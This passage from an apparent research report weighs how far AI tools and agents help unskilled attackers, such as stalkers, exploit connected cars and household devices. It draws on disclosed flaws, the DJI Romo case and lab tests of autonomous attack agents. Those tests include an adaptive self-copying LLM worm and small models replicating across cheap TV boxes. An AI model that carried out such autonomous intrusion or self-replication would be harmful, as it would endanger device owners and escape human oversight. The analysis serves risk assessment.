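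This kind of attack requires the attacker to be near the car already, which protects people well against criminals on another continent but poorly against someone who lives in the same town. It doesn't help anyone find a person who has moved away, but it could help a man who knows where his former partner parks.

The place of a flaw also affects how easily a company can repair it.

| Disclosure | Where the flaw was | Vehicles exposed | From first report to repair |
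|---|---|---|---|
| Jeep and related models (2015) | In the car, reachable over a mobile network | 1.4 million recalled | About 9 months |
| Kia (2024) | Website | Millions | About 9 weeks |
| Subaru (2025) | Employee website | Millions | About 16 hours |
| Two unnamed carmakers (2026) | Customer login system | Customers in several regions | About 2 hours |
| KARR alarm (2026) | Alarm in the car, reachable by Bluetooth | About 2 million | 18 months |

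The two flaws inside vehicles took much longer to repair than the three in online services, and the repairs required owners to act. According to UC San Diego's *Evaluating the Security of BLE-controlled Aftermarket Car Security Systems*, the researchers reported the alarm's flaw in January 2025, and the company took some early steps to limit it. The full update followed on 20 July 2026, and alarms without it still have the flaw.

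The table covers different companies, so it doesn't show a steady improvement over time, and Kia took nine weeks to fix a flaw that was also on a website. A company can quickly fix a flaw in a central service, but someone there still has to treat the report as urgent.

The number of vehicles a flaw affects matters less to a stalker, who is after one particular car, than to a thief, who can pick whichever car is easiest. A flaw in a single model probably won't affect the victim's car, but one that affects a carmaker's whole login system may expose anyone who drives a connected car of that brand.

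### No known crimes

None of the people who disclosed these flaws reported a crime committed through them. Kia and the carmaker in Zveare's case gave assurances about past misuse, and Curry gives the same assurance for Subaru. There is no such assurance for the 2026 login flaw. Mascellino points out that Shah and Curry report no malicious use but do not say whether they checked.

Criminals are unlikely to have used these flaws on a large scale, but the companies' assurances are much weaker evidence against rare, targeted use. If a gang had used the Kia flaw to unlock thousands of cars, the police, insurers and owners would have had a good chance of noticing. One man looking up one woman's car would have left far less evidence. When Curry and Shah added themselves to a friend's Subaru and unlocked it, she received no notification, text message or email. A victim in her position would have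 had nothing to report, and the carmaker would have had to spot a single improper lookup among all the ordinary ones.

### Can someone sabotage a moving car?

The Jeep demonstration showed that a moving car can be sabotaged remotely. Other researchers had already taken over a Chevrolet Impala from a distance in 2010. But the Jeep demonstration took place under special conditions. The attackers were two specialists who had spent a year on the problem, they used a vehicle they owned and had studied in detail, and Greenberg knew that something would happen.

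The later flaws gave attackers more limited control. They could use the functions in a carmaker's app, which do not include steering or braking. The engine stop in such an app normally lets owners turn off a car they started remotely. It isn't meant to cut the engine while someone is driving. The demonstrations used stationary cars, including a locked rental Kia, a friend's Subaru and a test car whose owner was present. Newser reports that Curry's group could not drive the Kias away. UC San Diego found a similar limit for the KARR alarm, which can prevent a car from starting but cannot stop one that is already running.

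Since 2015, many manufacturers have added a gateway, a component that filters messages between the parts of the car that connect to the internet and the parts that steer and brake. Many can also send security updates over the mobile network, so owners don't need a USB device to install them, and some governments have introduced security rules for manufacturers. These measures should make an attack like the one on the Jeep harder. The Kia and Subaru disclosures are not evidence that they do, because the researchers found what they needed in the online services and had no reason to test the barriers inside the cars.

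For someone worried about a particular person, the features of the carmaker's app may matter more than the brakes. The man in the Sydney case endangered his former partner on the road with a speed setting that the carmaker had provided. A gateway would not have stopped him, because the car was built to accept that command. The car would also accept commands from someone who took over an account through a security flaw. The danger to the driver then depends on what the carmaker allows the app to do.

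### How much skill the researchers needed

Earlier remote attacks on cars took years to develop and required specialists to work through obscure code in the vehicles' electronics. LeadingAge Ohio's *Thanks to a Simple Website Bug, Millions of Vehicles Could be Hacked* (2024), which reposts a WIRED report, contrasts those attacks with the simple website bug behind the Kia disclosure. Miller and Valasek spent a year on wireless control alone, after working with cables.

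Shah and Curry took about a day to find and report the Subaru flaw. Shah sent Curry the message that led them to it on 19 November 2024, and they reported it late the following night. Curry writes that he struggled to write about the flaw because most of his readers work in security and would already know the techniques, and he thought the consequences were the part worth describing.

The work was harder than that makes it sound. Curry's first idea failed, and he knew what to try next because he had spent several years looking for weaknesses in other carmakers' systems. Shah had made a career of finding flaws in websites. What these two men did in a day is weak evidence of how long a novice would need, or whether a novice would succeed at all. Some flaws also take longer to find. *unlocking any car from X brand in most of the world* (Shah, 2026) describes two weeks that Shah and Curry spent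 on one carmaker's login system in July 2026.

Attacking the Jeep required knowledge of its electronics, which few people have and which can't be learned without access to that kind of car. The Subaru attack relied instead on knowledge of how websites fail, which many people have and have written about extensively in public. The computer scientist Stefan Savage told reporters covering the Kia flaw that carmakers had given attackers much more to aim at by connecting cars to phones. Doing so also greatly increased the number of potential attackers.

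Finding a flaw and using one are separate tasks. To show Kia how serious the problem was, Curry's group built a simple tool that let a user enter a license plate and, about 30 seconds later, send commands to the car. The group never released the tool, and it no longer works because the flaw has been repaired. Operating it took no technical skill, so a user would not have needed help from an AI model.

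An AI model could therefore help a novice find a flaw, or help someone turn a known flaw into a tool that others can use. The second seems easier, since coding assistants routinely write simple programs around known methods. But a tool that exploits a flaw in a central service would work only until the carmaker fixed the flaw, which in the two most recent cases in the table took less than a day from the researchers' report. Finding a new flaw is harder, but the carmaker wouldn't know about it yet.

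None of these disclosures is a confirmed case of AI helping to find a flaw in a car. The Jeep work predates today's language models by years. Curry's account of the Subaru flaw mentions friends and ordinary security tools but no AI, and Mascellino's report on the 2026 login flaw doesn't mention AI either. This is weak evidence about what models can do, because researchers don't have to list every tool they use. Much of the work on the Subaru flaw was reading a website's code, recognising a familiar mistake and trying the next idea when one failed. A model can attempt all of that without access to a car. It might also supply some of the experience Curry used to decide where to look, which a novice would lack most. In one public case involving a household device, the owner of a robot vacuum came across a flaw in the manufacturer's service while working with an AI coding tool.

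## The robot vacuum flaw found with an AI coding tool

The owner was Sammy Azdoufal, a French programmer living in Barcelona, and the vacuum was a Romo from DJI, a Chinese company best known for drones. He bought it in December 2025 and decided to drive it with a PlayStation controller. He told AFP, in an interview carried in RTÉ's *French programmer says accidentally hacked 7,000 robot vacuums*, that he also wanted it to sound as if it were crying when its battery ran low.

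He used Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, to learn how DJI's phone app controlled the vacuum and to help him build his own app. When he looked for the battery level, DJI's remote service also sent him data from thousands of other people's vacuums because it didn't check which customer was entitled to which device.

### What he could reach

Azdoufal demonstrated his access to a reporter on 10 February 2026. The Verge's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor* describes vacuums appearing on a world map, each reporting which rooms it was cleaning and what obstacles it had encountered. The reporter wondered at first whether the AI tool had made them up. He asked a colleague who had just reviewed a Romo for its serial number. Azdoufal used the number to find the machine from another country and saw that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left. Within minutes he had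 a floor plan of the colleague's home that showed the correct shape and size of every room.

News reports give different totals because they count different things. Nine minutes into the demonstration, Azdoufal's laptop had listed about 6,700 devices in 24 countries. The figure of 7,000 is an approximate count of the vacuums. DJI had also sold roughly that many Romos, according to TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026), an automated summary of an interview with him. The total of more than 10,000 includes DJI's portable power stations, which used the same service. Those are large batteries, so the vacuum count is the relevant one for spying on a home.

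The evidence is stronger for the exposed floor plans than for access to live video and audio. The Verge checked the floor plan against a real home. Azdoufal said he could also steer other people's vacuums, watch through their cameras and listen through their microphones, and that he had tested this with a friend. DJI had blocked those functions before the demonstration, so the reporter saw live video only from Azdoufal's own vacuum. But DJI acknowledged that the flaw could in theory have allowed unauthorised access to live video, which supports his claim about the cameras.

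### How he reported it, and what DJI did

Azdoufal emailed DJI and got no immediate reply. DJI had a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders who report security flaws, but TBPN Digest says he found that its website was entirely in Chinese. He posted about his discovery on X as he went along and contacted The Verge. When the reporter told him that some people would say he had given DJI too little time, he answered that following the rules would probably have left the flaw open for longer.

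Posting about an unfixed flaw in cameras inside people's homes was risky, because readers could have looked for it. But DJI's conduct gives Azdoufal's argument some support. About half an hour before the demonstration, the company told The Verge that it had resolved the issue the week before. Thousands of vacuums then reported in during the demonstration. DJI later explained that it had released a first update on 8 February without applying it to every part of the service, and had completed the fix with a second on 10 February. By the next morning Azdoufal could not reach any vacuum, including his own. Owners did not have to do anything.

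DJI says it found the flaw itself in late January and had begun fixing it before the publicity. Azdoufal doesn't believe that. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement*, published in March, adds that two independent researchers reported the same flaw through the bounty programme. Azdoufal's Sessionize speaker profile, *Sammy Azdoufal*, says DJI paid him $30,000.

DJI's statements about past misuse changed slightly. In February it told The Verge that nearly all the activity it had identified came from researchers testing their own devices, with "only a handful of potential exceptions". In its March statement, DJI said it had found no evidence of anyone misusing customers' data and did not mention the exceptions. Like the carmakers' assurances, neither statement rules out a stalker having looked into a single home.

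DJI also stressed that it encrypts the data travelling between a vacuum and its servers. This keeps outsiders from reading the data on the way, but it doesn't help when the service sends the data to the wrong customer. The March statement lists three security certifications that the Romo already held. If it held them in January, they did not prevent this mistake.

### What Claude Code contributed

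Claude Code helped with reverse engineering, or working out how a product operates without its maker's designs. Azdoufal needed to know what DJI's app sent to the service and what came back, and he needed a program that could do the same. TBPN Digest reports that he was steering the vacuum manually within an hour of starting. Nobody timed him doing the work without the tool, so the time it saved is unknown.

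He also had relevant experience. AFP reports that he used to work in cybersecurity and was head of artificial intelligence at a holiday rental platform, although Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026) presents him as an amateur and he told The Verge that he isn't a security professional. His speaker profile, written after the case, describes him as an independent security researcher who went on to audit a company's household devices between February and April 2026. He may have approached the Romo as a hobby, but he had the background to tell when the tool was wrong and to understand what he had found.

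A later case involved someone with even more expertise. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Amazon security engineer hacks PC accessories with Claude Opus* reported that Chaz Schlarp, a senior security engineer, had modified the built-in software of his own webcam, microphone and other accessories. Claude Opus did most of the work, in hours. Schlarp's case and Azdoufal's are both good evidence that AI saves skilled people time, but neither shows what the same tool would do for someone who had never written a program.

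If the flaw had not existed, Claude Code would only have given Azdoufal a vacuum he could drive with a game controller. A man with his experience could probably have found the flaw without the tool, though with more work. But the tool may have affected whether he bothered to try. Many people who would not spend several weekends on a novelty project like this might spend an evening on it. If AI makes such projects quicker, more owners will attempt them and more will stumble on flaws they were not looking for, which is the volume uplift described earlier.

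### An AI problem or a severe flaw

Reporters and security writers disagreed about what the case showed. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* connected it to a worry that AI coding tools help people with less technical knowledge exploit flaws. Fortune (2026) presented it as a cybersecurity nightmare in which AI played a central part. Schneier (2026) wrote two sentences about it in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* and did not mention AI. In the second, he wrote that the Internet of Things is "horribly insecure, but we already knew that". The omission is notable because Schneier expects AI to separate skill from ability.

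The history of these products supports Schneier's view. DroneXL (2026) compares the Romo flaw with a lapse in 2017, when DJI left credentials in public code and exposed customers' data. It argues that the company treated access control as an afterthought both times. The 2017 lapse happened before AI coding assistants existed. The Verge notes that in 2024 hackers took over another brand's robot vacuums, chased pets with them and shouted racist slurs through them. It also cites South Korean government tests from 2025 that found ways to view camera images or steal photos from several vacuums. Samsung's and LG's models did well in those tests, so companies can evidently build these machines with better protection.

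DJI's account of the discovery also suggests that the flaw was probably not hard to find, since several people found it at about the same time. DJI says its staff found the flaw in a routine review and two outside researchers reported it independently. If so, at least one person besides Azdoufal found it within a few weeks. It is not publicly known whether the others used AI.

AI can matter even when a flaw is easy to exploit. If a service carefully checks who may control which devices, an attacker has to defeat those checks, and a tool that speeds up programming may not help much. DJI's service lacked the crucial check, so the main obstacle left was building an app that could communicate with it, which Claude Code helped with. A coding tool can remove a larger share of the remaining difficulty when the flaw is more severe.

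The possible uplift for a novice was therefore large. Noticing the problem took little expertise once thousands of strangers' vacuums had appeared on the screen. Getting that far was the hard part, and nobody knows whether a beginner with Claude Code would have managed it in early 2026. The case is a single success by a skilled person, so it does not show how often novices would succeed with or without the tool. Owners whose projects failed, or worked without revealing anything, had no story for reporters. Laboratory tests of AI agents on household devices can count the failures, and the records of low-skilled criminals who used AI for other attacks show more directly what such people can do.

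The case is strong evidence of a severe flaw but only weak evidence that AI has removed the need for skill. It is also not evidence that skill is still needed, because nobody without it tried.

### From thousands of homes to one

Someone who wants to harm a particular person gains little from access to thousands of robot vacuums in unknown homes. The victim has to own one of the vacuums, and the attacker has to know which one is hers.

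The first condition almost always fails when an attacker chooses a victim without regard to her vacuum. If the 24 countries had 200 million households in total (a round figure used only for illustration), then with 7,000 Romos in use, about 1 household in 29,000 would have one.

Picking out a particular person's vacuum would also have been difficult. The Verge's description of the data mentions no owners' names or street addresses. It says that Azdoufal could work out a vacuum's rough location from its internet address, and DroneDJ (2026) also calls that location approximate. A floor plan shows the shape of a home but not who lives in it. By contrast, TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* reported a flaw, since patched by the manufacturer, that exposed robot mowers' GPS positions, which can tie a mower to a particular house.

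The Verge's test with the colleague's vacuum is closer to what a stalker would want, because it targeted a known device in a known home. Azdoufal needed the vacuum's serial number, which the colleague supplied willingly. A stranger would have had trouble getting it. A former partner who had bought the vacuum or lived with it might already have had the number and would certainly have known that the victim owned the vacuum, so the odds of 1 in 29,000 wouldn't apply.

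This matters for the kind of attacker described earlier, who has lost his login and lacks technical skill. He knows things about the victim that he couldn't get from a model, and a model can help with the programming he can't do. If such a man had found the flaw before DJI fixed it, he might have seen and heard inside a home he no longer had any right to enter. If the victim had moved and taken the vacuum along, even a rough location could have narrowed his search to one town. Nothing published suggests that anyone did this, and DJI's repair blocks this method.

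### A harmless request

Azdoufal asked for help with a machine he owned, for a purpose nobody would have objected to. Owners have many ordinary reasons to want their own software for a device, such as an official app that works badly. In the same month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Engineer finds his smart sleep mask can read other people's brainwaves*, another engineer working on his own device also gained access to strangers' data.

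A refusal by the AI model could have done little here. A model refuses when a request looks harmful or the user reveals a harmful purpose, and neither was true at the start of this project. As far as the published accounts show, nobody involved knew the service would send other people's data until it did. A rule strict enough to stop Azdoufal at that stage would have stopped every owner with a similar project, and nearly all of them would have reached only their own device. Someone with bad intentions could also have bought a Romo and made the same request.

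A safeguard would have had more evidence to act on once the data arrived. A coding tool could detect that the replies concern thousands of devices, stop collecting them and advise the user to report the problem. A list of thousands of vacuums belonging to one customer seems odd enough for a model to flag, even if, as Android Authority concluded, an AI can generate code without understanding what it is doing. None of the main accounts describes how Claude Code responded when the list appeared.

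By going further, Azdoufal convinced a sceptical reporter, and the test on the colleague's vacuum, done with permission, showed that DJI's first repair was incomplete. His catalogue of 6,700 devices is harder to defend, because their owners had not given permission. It would have been sensible for an AI tool to help with the test but not the catalogue, though it would have had to rely on the user's claim about who had given permission. By then the user would also have known that the flaw existed and could have continued with another tool.

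DJI's repair protected every owner, regardless of what software an intruder used or what instructions he had given it. The company's second-generation Romo, announced in September 2026, also has a mode that cuts the vacuum's internet connection, according to TechRadar's *DJI's second-gen Romo robot vacuum*. By then, Azdoufal's wife had taken the simpler precaution of covering the first model's camera.

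## AI agents tested against household devices

Azdoufal used an AI tool to speed up a project that he directed himself. An AI agent, a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps, might do a whole job after a single instruction, so the user's own skill would matter much less. Researchers have begun to measure how well agents attack devices and networks without human guidance. The success rates are high, but the agents in these tests started with access or information that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

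### A 95% success rate on practice devices

In *VEXAIoT*, Swinea, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built a two-agent system for attacking household-type devices. One agent looked for weaknesses and planned the attack, and the other carried it out and reported back so that they could try again after a failure. Both ran on OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.1, which several newer models have since overtaken.

Their main target was a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, which acted as a router. It ran a practice system that security specialists had filled with deliberate weaknesses for training. The weaknesses cover nine of the ten categories on a widely used list of security problems in connected devices, leaving out only poor physical protection, which can't be reproduced in software. The researchers also tried three scenarios on a second practice system, which imitates an ordinary server but shares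 some weak points with connected devices.

| Practice system | Scenarios | Runs | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected device | 10 | 200 | 189 | 94.5% |
| Ordinary server | 3 | 60 | 58 | 96.7% |
| Both | 13 | 260 | 247 | 95.0% |

The agents had a different goal in each scenario. They recovered a user's password, read a database of invented users that included location coordinates, shut down a network service until someone restarted it, and erased the device's activity records. Erased records would be a serious problem for survivors of abuse, who already struggle to prove what happened. On the device system, most scenarios took less than a minute on average and the slowest took about two minutes and 20 seconds.

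The model's refusals caused seven of the 13 failures. Five came from faulty commands that the agents did not correct, and one from output the model made up. Newer models would probably write fewer faulty commands. Refusals depend on what the developer allows, but they ended fewer than 3% of the runs.

Swinea and colleagues ran 13 scenarios 20 times each, for a total of 260 runs. The repeats show that the agents were consistent, but only the 13 scenarios count as a sample for judging how agents would do against other flaws. The agents succeeded at least 80% of the time in every scenario. Even if the 13 had been a random sample of household flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws that agents can exploit would extend down to about 75%. They weren't a random sample, because the flaws were designed for learners to find.

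The model's training data may also have included the exercise. In output printed in the paper, the model names the practice system and bases a choice partly on how the exercise was designed. The name came from either its training data or its instructions. A model attacking a real doorbell could not rely on remembering an intended solution, because the device has none.

Nobody in the study attempted the same scenarios with ordinary tools, so it provides no success rate without AI (p0) from which to calculate uplift. Learners work through these practice systems by hand, so p0 is above zero for people with some training, but it is unknown for complete novices.

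A second project, described in *ALIoTh* (Pironti, Arena and colleagues, 2026), plans to test a team of agents on more familiar targets: a camera with outdated software, a smart plug and a gateway that passes messages between devices, all with known flaws. The paper gives no results because the experiments were still under way. The design assumes that the attacker can join the home network and has a list of the devices on it, with their makes, models and software versions. A company that orders a security test can supply such a list, but a stranger attacking somebody's home would have to compile it. The design also lets a human operator step in when the agents are unsure.

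### A worm that adapts to each machine

A worm is a malicious program that copies itself from one computer to another. Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks, so fixing the flaws those attacks relied on stopped them. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack for each machine it targets.

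The researchers ran 15 experiments on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including servers, office computers and connected devices. They gave each machine common weaknesses of the kind found in real companies. Each experiment lasted seven days, and the worm ran without human help. On average, it correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took control of 23.1 machines (70%) and copied itself to 20.4 (62%). The copies made further copies, for up to seven generations.

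Three of the flaws the worm exploited became public only after the model's training had ended, and the worm learned of them by reading the published warnings. Such warnings are meant to help people protect themselves, but they help only those who install the repair before an attacker acts. Companies often take too long, as Guan and colleagues point out, and many households never check for updates to a smart plug or a camera.

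The worm used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run outside its developer's supervision. The model needed only one graphics processor, but that is still far more computing power than a thermostat has. Connected devices on the test network could extend the worm's reach, but they had to send their queries to more powerful machines that the worm had already taken over. A gaming computer might be powerful enough, but many homes have no such machine.

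The researchers ran the experiment in an isolated virtual environment (Scientific American, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*) and withheld details of how the worm works. They did not design it to hide, but hiding would matter in a real attack that lasted a week, since somebody might notice a machine behaving strangely.

A worm is also poorly suited to attacking one person, because it spreads wherever it can. Nicolas Papernot, who co-wrote the study, said in an interview with Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Hackers' new weapon could soon hide in your smart home*, that attackers could use household devices to reach more sensitive devices or to supply computing power for attacks on places such as hospitals. An attacker with either aim would not care who lived in the house. The residents might end up with a slow or broken device, which is very different from being watched by a former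 partner.

### Small models on cheap television boxes

The worm from Papernot's team needed a graphics processor, but Anthropic has since looked at whether a worm could run without one. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) warn that small models may be only months from being able to copy themselves across commercial household devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand television boxes.

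*Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers divided a model among 15 real television boxes that cost about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the whole model, but together the boxes ran it slowly. In related tests, an even smaller model got an AI model working on eight of nine types of hardware.

In another experiment, Anthropic placed a worm on a simulated network of eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices, and told it to copy itself to the others and start a working model on each. Among the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, a larger one from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed every step. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is wide, from about 28% to more than 99%.

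Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in order. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this simplified test by the end of 2026 if the models keep improving at their past rate. They say worms built on small models may be possible soon afterwards.

Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, thinks the experiment was "engineered to succeed". He objected that the researchers' own software launched the programs, that the researchers told the programs to spread, and that they let anyone into the target machines without a password. The lack of a password most limits how far the result applies to homes, because the experiment tested whether a model could copy itself and start up on another machine, but not whether it could get past a login. The instruction to spread matters less when the concern is misuse, because a malicious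 person would give the same instruction.

Anthropic expects such a worm to be hard to stop but slow, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days. If the number doubled every three days, for example, it would grow from one to a million in about two months. Even then, whoever released the worm would not know which devices belonged to a particular person.

### A company network with no planted flaws

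Researchers chose or created the weak points in the tests described so far. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder test on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

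AI models had quickly become better at attacking networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulation of a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company, which the institute estimated would take people 20 hours. By December, models could defeat a much better protected network by finding routes that its builders had not intended.

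The test conditions favored the models in other ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The institute had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, the measures that stop or detect misuse, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing, a price that would deter few people if safeguards failed.

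Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, report that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by urging organisations to reassess their defences. Few households have anyone to do this, whereas a company can assign it to its security staff.

### Getting from the laboratory to one home

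The tests had different targets, but none of them measured an attack on a chosen person from start to finish.

| Test | Target | Weaknesses | What the attacker had at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEXAIoT | Two virtual practice systems | Deliberate and already documented | Network access and the target's address | 247 of 260 runs |
| Adaptive worm | 33 virtual machines | Common types, placed by researchers | A machine on the network | Copied to 20.4 machines on average |
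| Anthropic's copying test | Eight simulated devices | No login required | A machine on the network | All eight in four of five trials (GLM-5.2) |
| Zero Energy | Simulated company network | None planted | A head start from a setup error | Every completed run (two models) |

The two studies that come closest to household devices, VEXAIoT and the planned ALIoTh tests, start with the attacker already on the victim's network. A remote attacker would first have to gain access to that network. The Kia, Subaru and Romo flaws were in remote services, so exploiting them did not require that access. Pironti and colleagues acknowledge that remote services can give indirect access to a device, but their planned ALIoTh targets are all on the local network. VEXAIoT's 95% figure therefore does not apply to the type of flaw that has exposed the most people.

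An attacker who wants to harm one person also has to identify that person's device. In VEXAIoT, there was only one target, and the user typed in its address. As with the Romo, a stranger would struggle to identify the right device, but a former partner who had lived with it would not.

The laboratory success rate is thus only the last in a series of probabilities. An invented example shows how much the earlier ones matter. Each percentage applies only if the conditions above it have been met.

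| Condition (invented figures) | Stranger | Former partner who lived in the home |
|---|---|---|
| The home has a device with a known, unrepaired flaw | 30% | 30% |
| The attacker can get onto the home network | 2% | 60% |
| The attacker picks out the right device | 50% | 95% |
| The agent's attack succeeds | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 0.3% | 16% |

The former partner is more than 50 times as likely as the stranger to succeed with the same agent, although it performs equally well for both men once it has a target. For devices this weak, ordinary precautions can matter more than the next improvement in AI models. A perfect agent would raise the former partner's chance of success only from 16% to 17%. If changing the Wi-Fi password cut his chance of getting onto the network to the stranger's 2%, his overall chance would fall to about 0.5%.

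Real hardware would cause further difficulties. VEXAIoT and the worm study used virtual machines, which researchers can restore after a failed attempt. A real camera might freeze, and its owner might unplug it or wonder what was wrong. Household devices also run many different operating systems and communicate in different ways, and Pironti and colleagues describe this variety as a major obstacle to testing them. Anthropic did use physical television boxes, but it tested whether the boxes could run a model, not whether a model could break into them.

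Gaining technical control of a device does not by itself harm anyone. No test asked an agent to track someone's movements for a week or frighten someone with a thermostat. The database in VEXAIoT came closest because it held people's locations, but the people were fictional. Control of a camera would give a stalker most of what he needs, but he would still have to find some use for a router or a smart plug.

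### The case that homes are just as weak

Many household devices may be no better protected than the practice systems. Papernot told Vennavally-Rao that smart home gadgets are "typically very poorly secured" because people used to consider them low-value targets. Swinea and colleagues list the usual reasons: cheap devices have little computing power to spare for strong encryption, they receive few updates, and many ship with publicly known passwords. The practice systems reproduce these faults because the faults are common.

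Many real products have the kinds of flaws that researchers plant in tests, so planted flaws alone are not a good reason to dismiss a test. DJI's failure to check access was a mistake basic enough for a training exercise, and about two million vehicles had the flawed KARR alarm.

The AI Security Institute has cautioned that its simulated networks have no human defenders or defensive tools, and that models are not penalised for setting off alerts. An ordinary house has no such defences either, so in this respect the simulation resembles a home more closely than it does a well-run company such as a bank. The defenders who could help a household work for the manufacturer, and they can see only what passes through its remote service.

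This is persuasive for old, cheap devices that their makers have stopped updating, but less so for connected devices in general, which vary a great deal, as the South Korean vacuum tests showed. None of these studies measured how many homes contain a device with a known, unrepaired flaw. The invented example uses 30% for that share, and the result for every attacker is proportional to it.

If homes really are this weak, AI may also add less than the laboratory results suggest. An attacker hardly needs an agent for a device that still has a publicly known password. Uplift should be largest for flaws like the Romo's, which are simple to exploit once someone has done some programming. VEXAIoT provides little evidence about well-protected products, which used to require an expert to attack. Zero Energy suggests that the newest models could make a difference there, but its test was on a company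 network, which is weak evidence about household devices such as doorbells.

### Cars

None of these tests included a car, a car app or a carmaker's remote service. For cars, the network test may be more informative than the tests on household devices, because the Kia, Subaru and 2026 login flaws were in companies' online systems. That test shows that a model can find its own route through a complicated system. But taking over an office network differs from finding a mistake in how a website matches customers to cars. Real carmakers also have staff who may notice an intrusion.

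The AI Security Institute switched off the strongest models' safeguards for these tests, but the public versions have them, so it also matters when comparable open-weight models arrive. In its 2025 tests, the institute found that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones at cyber tasks, and later testing found a narrower gap. With a similar delay, freely available models would match the skill shown on Zero Energy during 2027. The institute warns against assuming that open-weight models will repeat the leading models' most recent jumps.

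### Experts built the agents

The agents ran without human help once started, but specialists had prepared them. University security researchers designed VEXAIoT, supplied its tools and decided what would count as success. Guan and colleagues credit much of their worm's performance to the software they built around the model. In earlier evaluations, small models lost track of the task, did not retain passwords they had found and repeated failed attacks. The researchers' software gave the model a memory and supplied the technical information it lacked, but a novice who downloaded the same model would not have that software.

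That protection could be temporary, because such software has to be built only once. Other people could then use it without understanding how it works, as they could have used the Kia tool that Curry's group built. Guan and colleagues restrict access to their worm's code for this reason. If someone else released a comparable system, a novice would only have to get it running and choose a target.

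The laboratory tests measure only how the AI performs alone, which is one of the conditions that Vaccaro and colleagues recommend comparing to measure uplift. Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of attempts once it is running, but only one novice in ten can get it running. The novices' success rate would then be about 9.5%, and the uplift would be smaller still if some of them could have succeeded without the agent. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and estimating the real one requires evidence about novices, which tests of agents alone don't provide.

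## Unskilled attackers who used AI

Researchers can learn what novices can do with AI by running experiments in which only some participants get a model, or by studying the files that careless criminals leave behind. Both methods suggest that chatbots made beginners faster but did not make them competent. The agents of 2026 may have removed much of that limit, though the evidence comes mostly from researchers who ran the agents themselves.

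### From four beginners to a trial of 157 people

DFRLab's *Hacking with AI*, published in 2024 by the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, describes a now-dated experiment from June 2023. Four people spent a week playing online games that teach basic hacking skills. Three had never written code, and the fourth had three years' experience. On each level they used either Google Search or ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

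ChatGPT saved participants time on small jobs, such as writing a single command, but on harder levels they could not tell when it was wrong. In one task, they had to work backwards through code to recover a hidden value, and ChatGPT once returned an answer with 25 of its 30 characters correct. The beginning and end were right, so a quick check would have missed the errors. One participant lost more than an hour to a wrong answer of this kind. The same person called ChatGPT's friendliness a "false comfort" and said that people who see conflicting search results at least learn not to trust what they find.

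Four people are too few to estimate a success rate, and GPT-3.5 is many generations old. GPT-3.5 also could not run the code it wrote, so the beginner had to notice the mistake. An agent runs its own code and retries when it fails, so the user has less to check.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the UK's AI Security Institute commissioned from RAND, a US research organisation. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people attempted three attack chains, each a series of security tasks that made up a complete operation. The researchers randomly assigned half to use leading models of the time, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, while the other half worked without AI.

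On the easiest chain, novices with AI had a completion rate 18 percentage points higher than novices without it. For participants with technical backgrounds, the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the estimates were not statistically significant. As a rough illustration of why, suppose novices made up half of each group and 20% of those without AI finished the easiest chain (both figures are invented). The 95% confidence interval for an 18-point gain would then run from about −2 to 38 points, a range that includes both no effect and a very large one.

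Novices gained the most on the first questions in each chain. The models taught them some basics or encouraged them enough to carry on, which Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. Encouragement probably matters less for a stalker, who has a motive that a paid or volunteer participant lacks.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. Comparing only the people who finished can also understate how much AI helped, because slow participants who would have given up without it may finish and lower the AI group's average speed.

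### The same challenges a few months later

The trial's main result was soon out of date. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, running Anthropic models available in April 2026. The agent solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful security knowledge, and they had to intervene only when a process froze. They conclude that anyone who can install the tool can now do things that technically trained people could not do in eight hours with the chatbots of August 2025.

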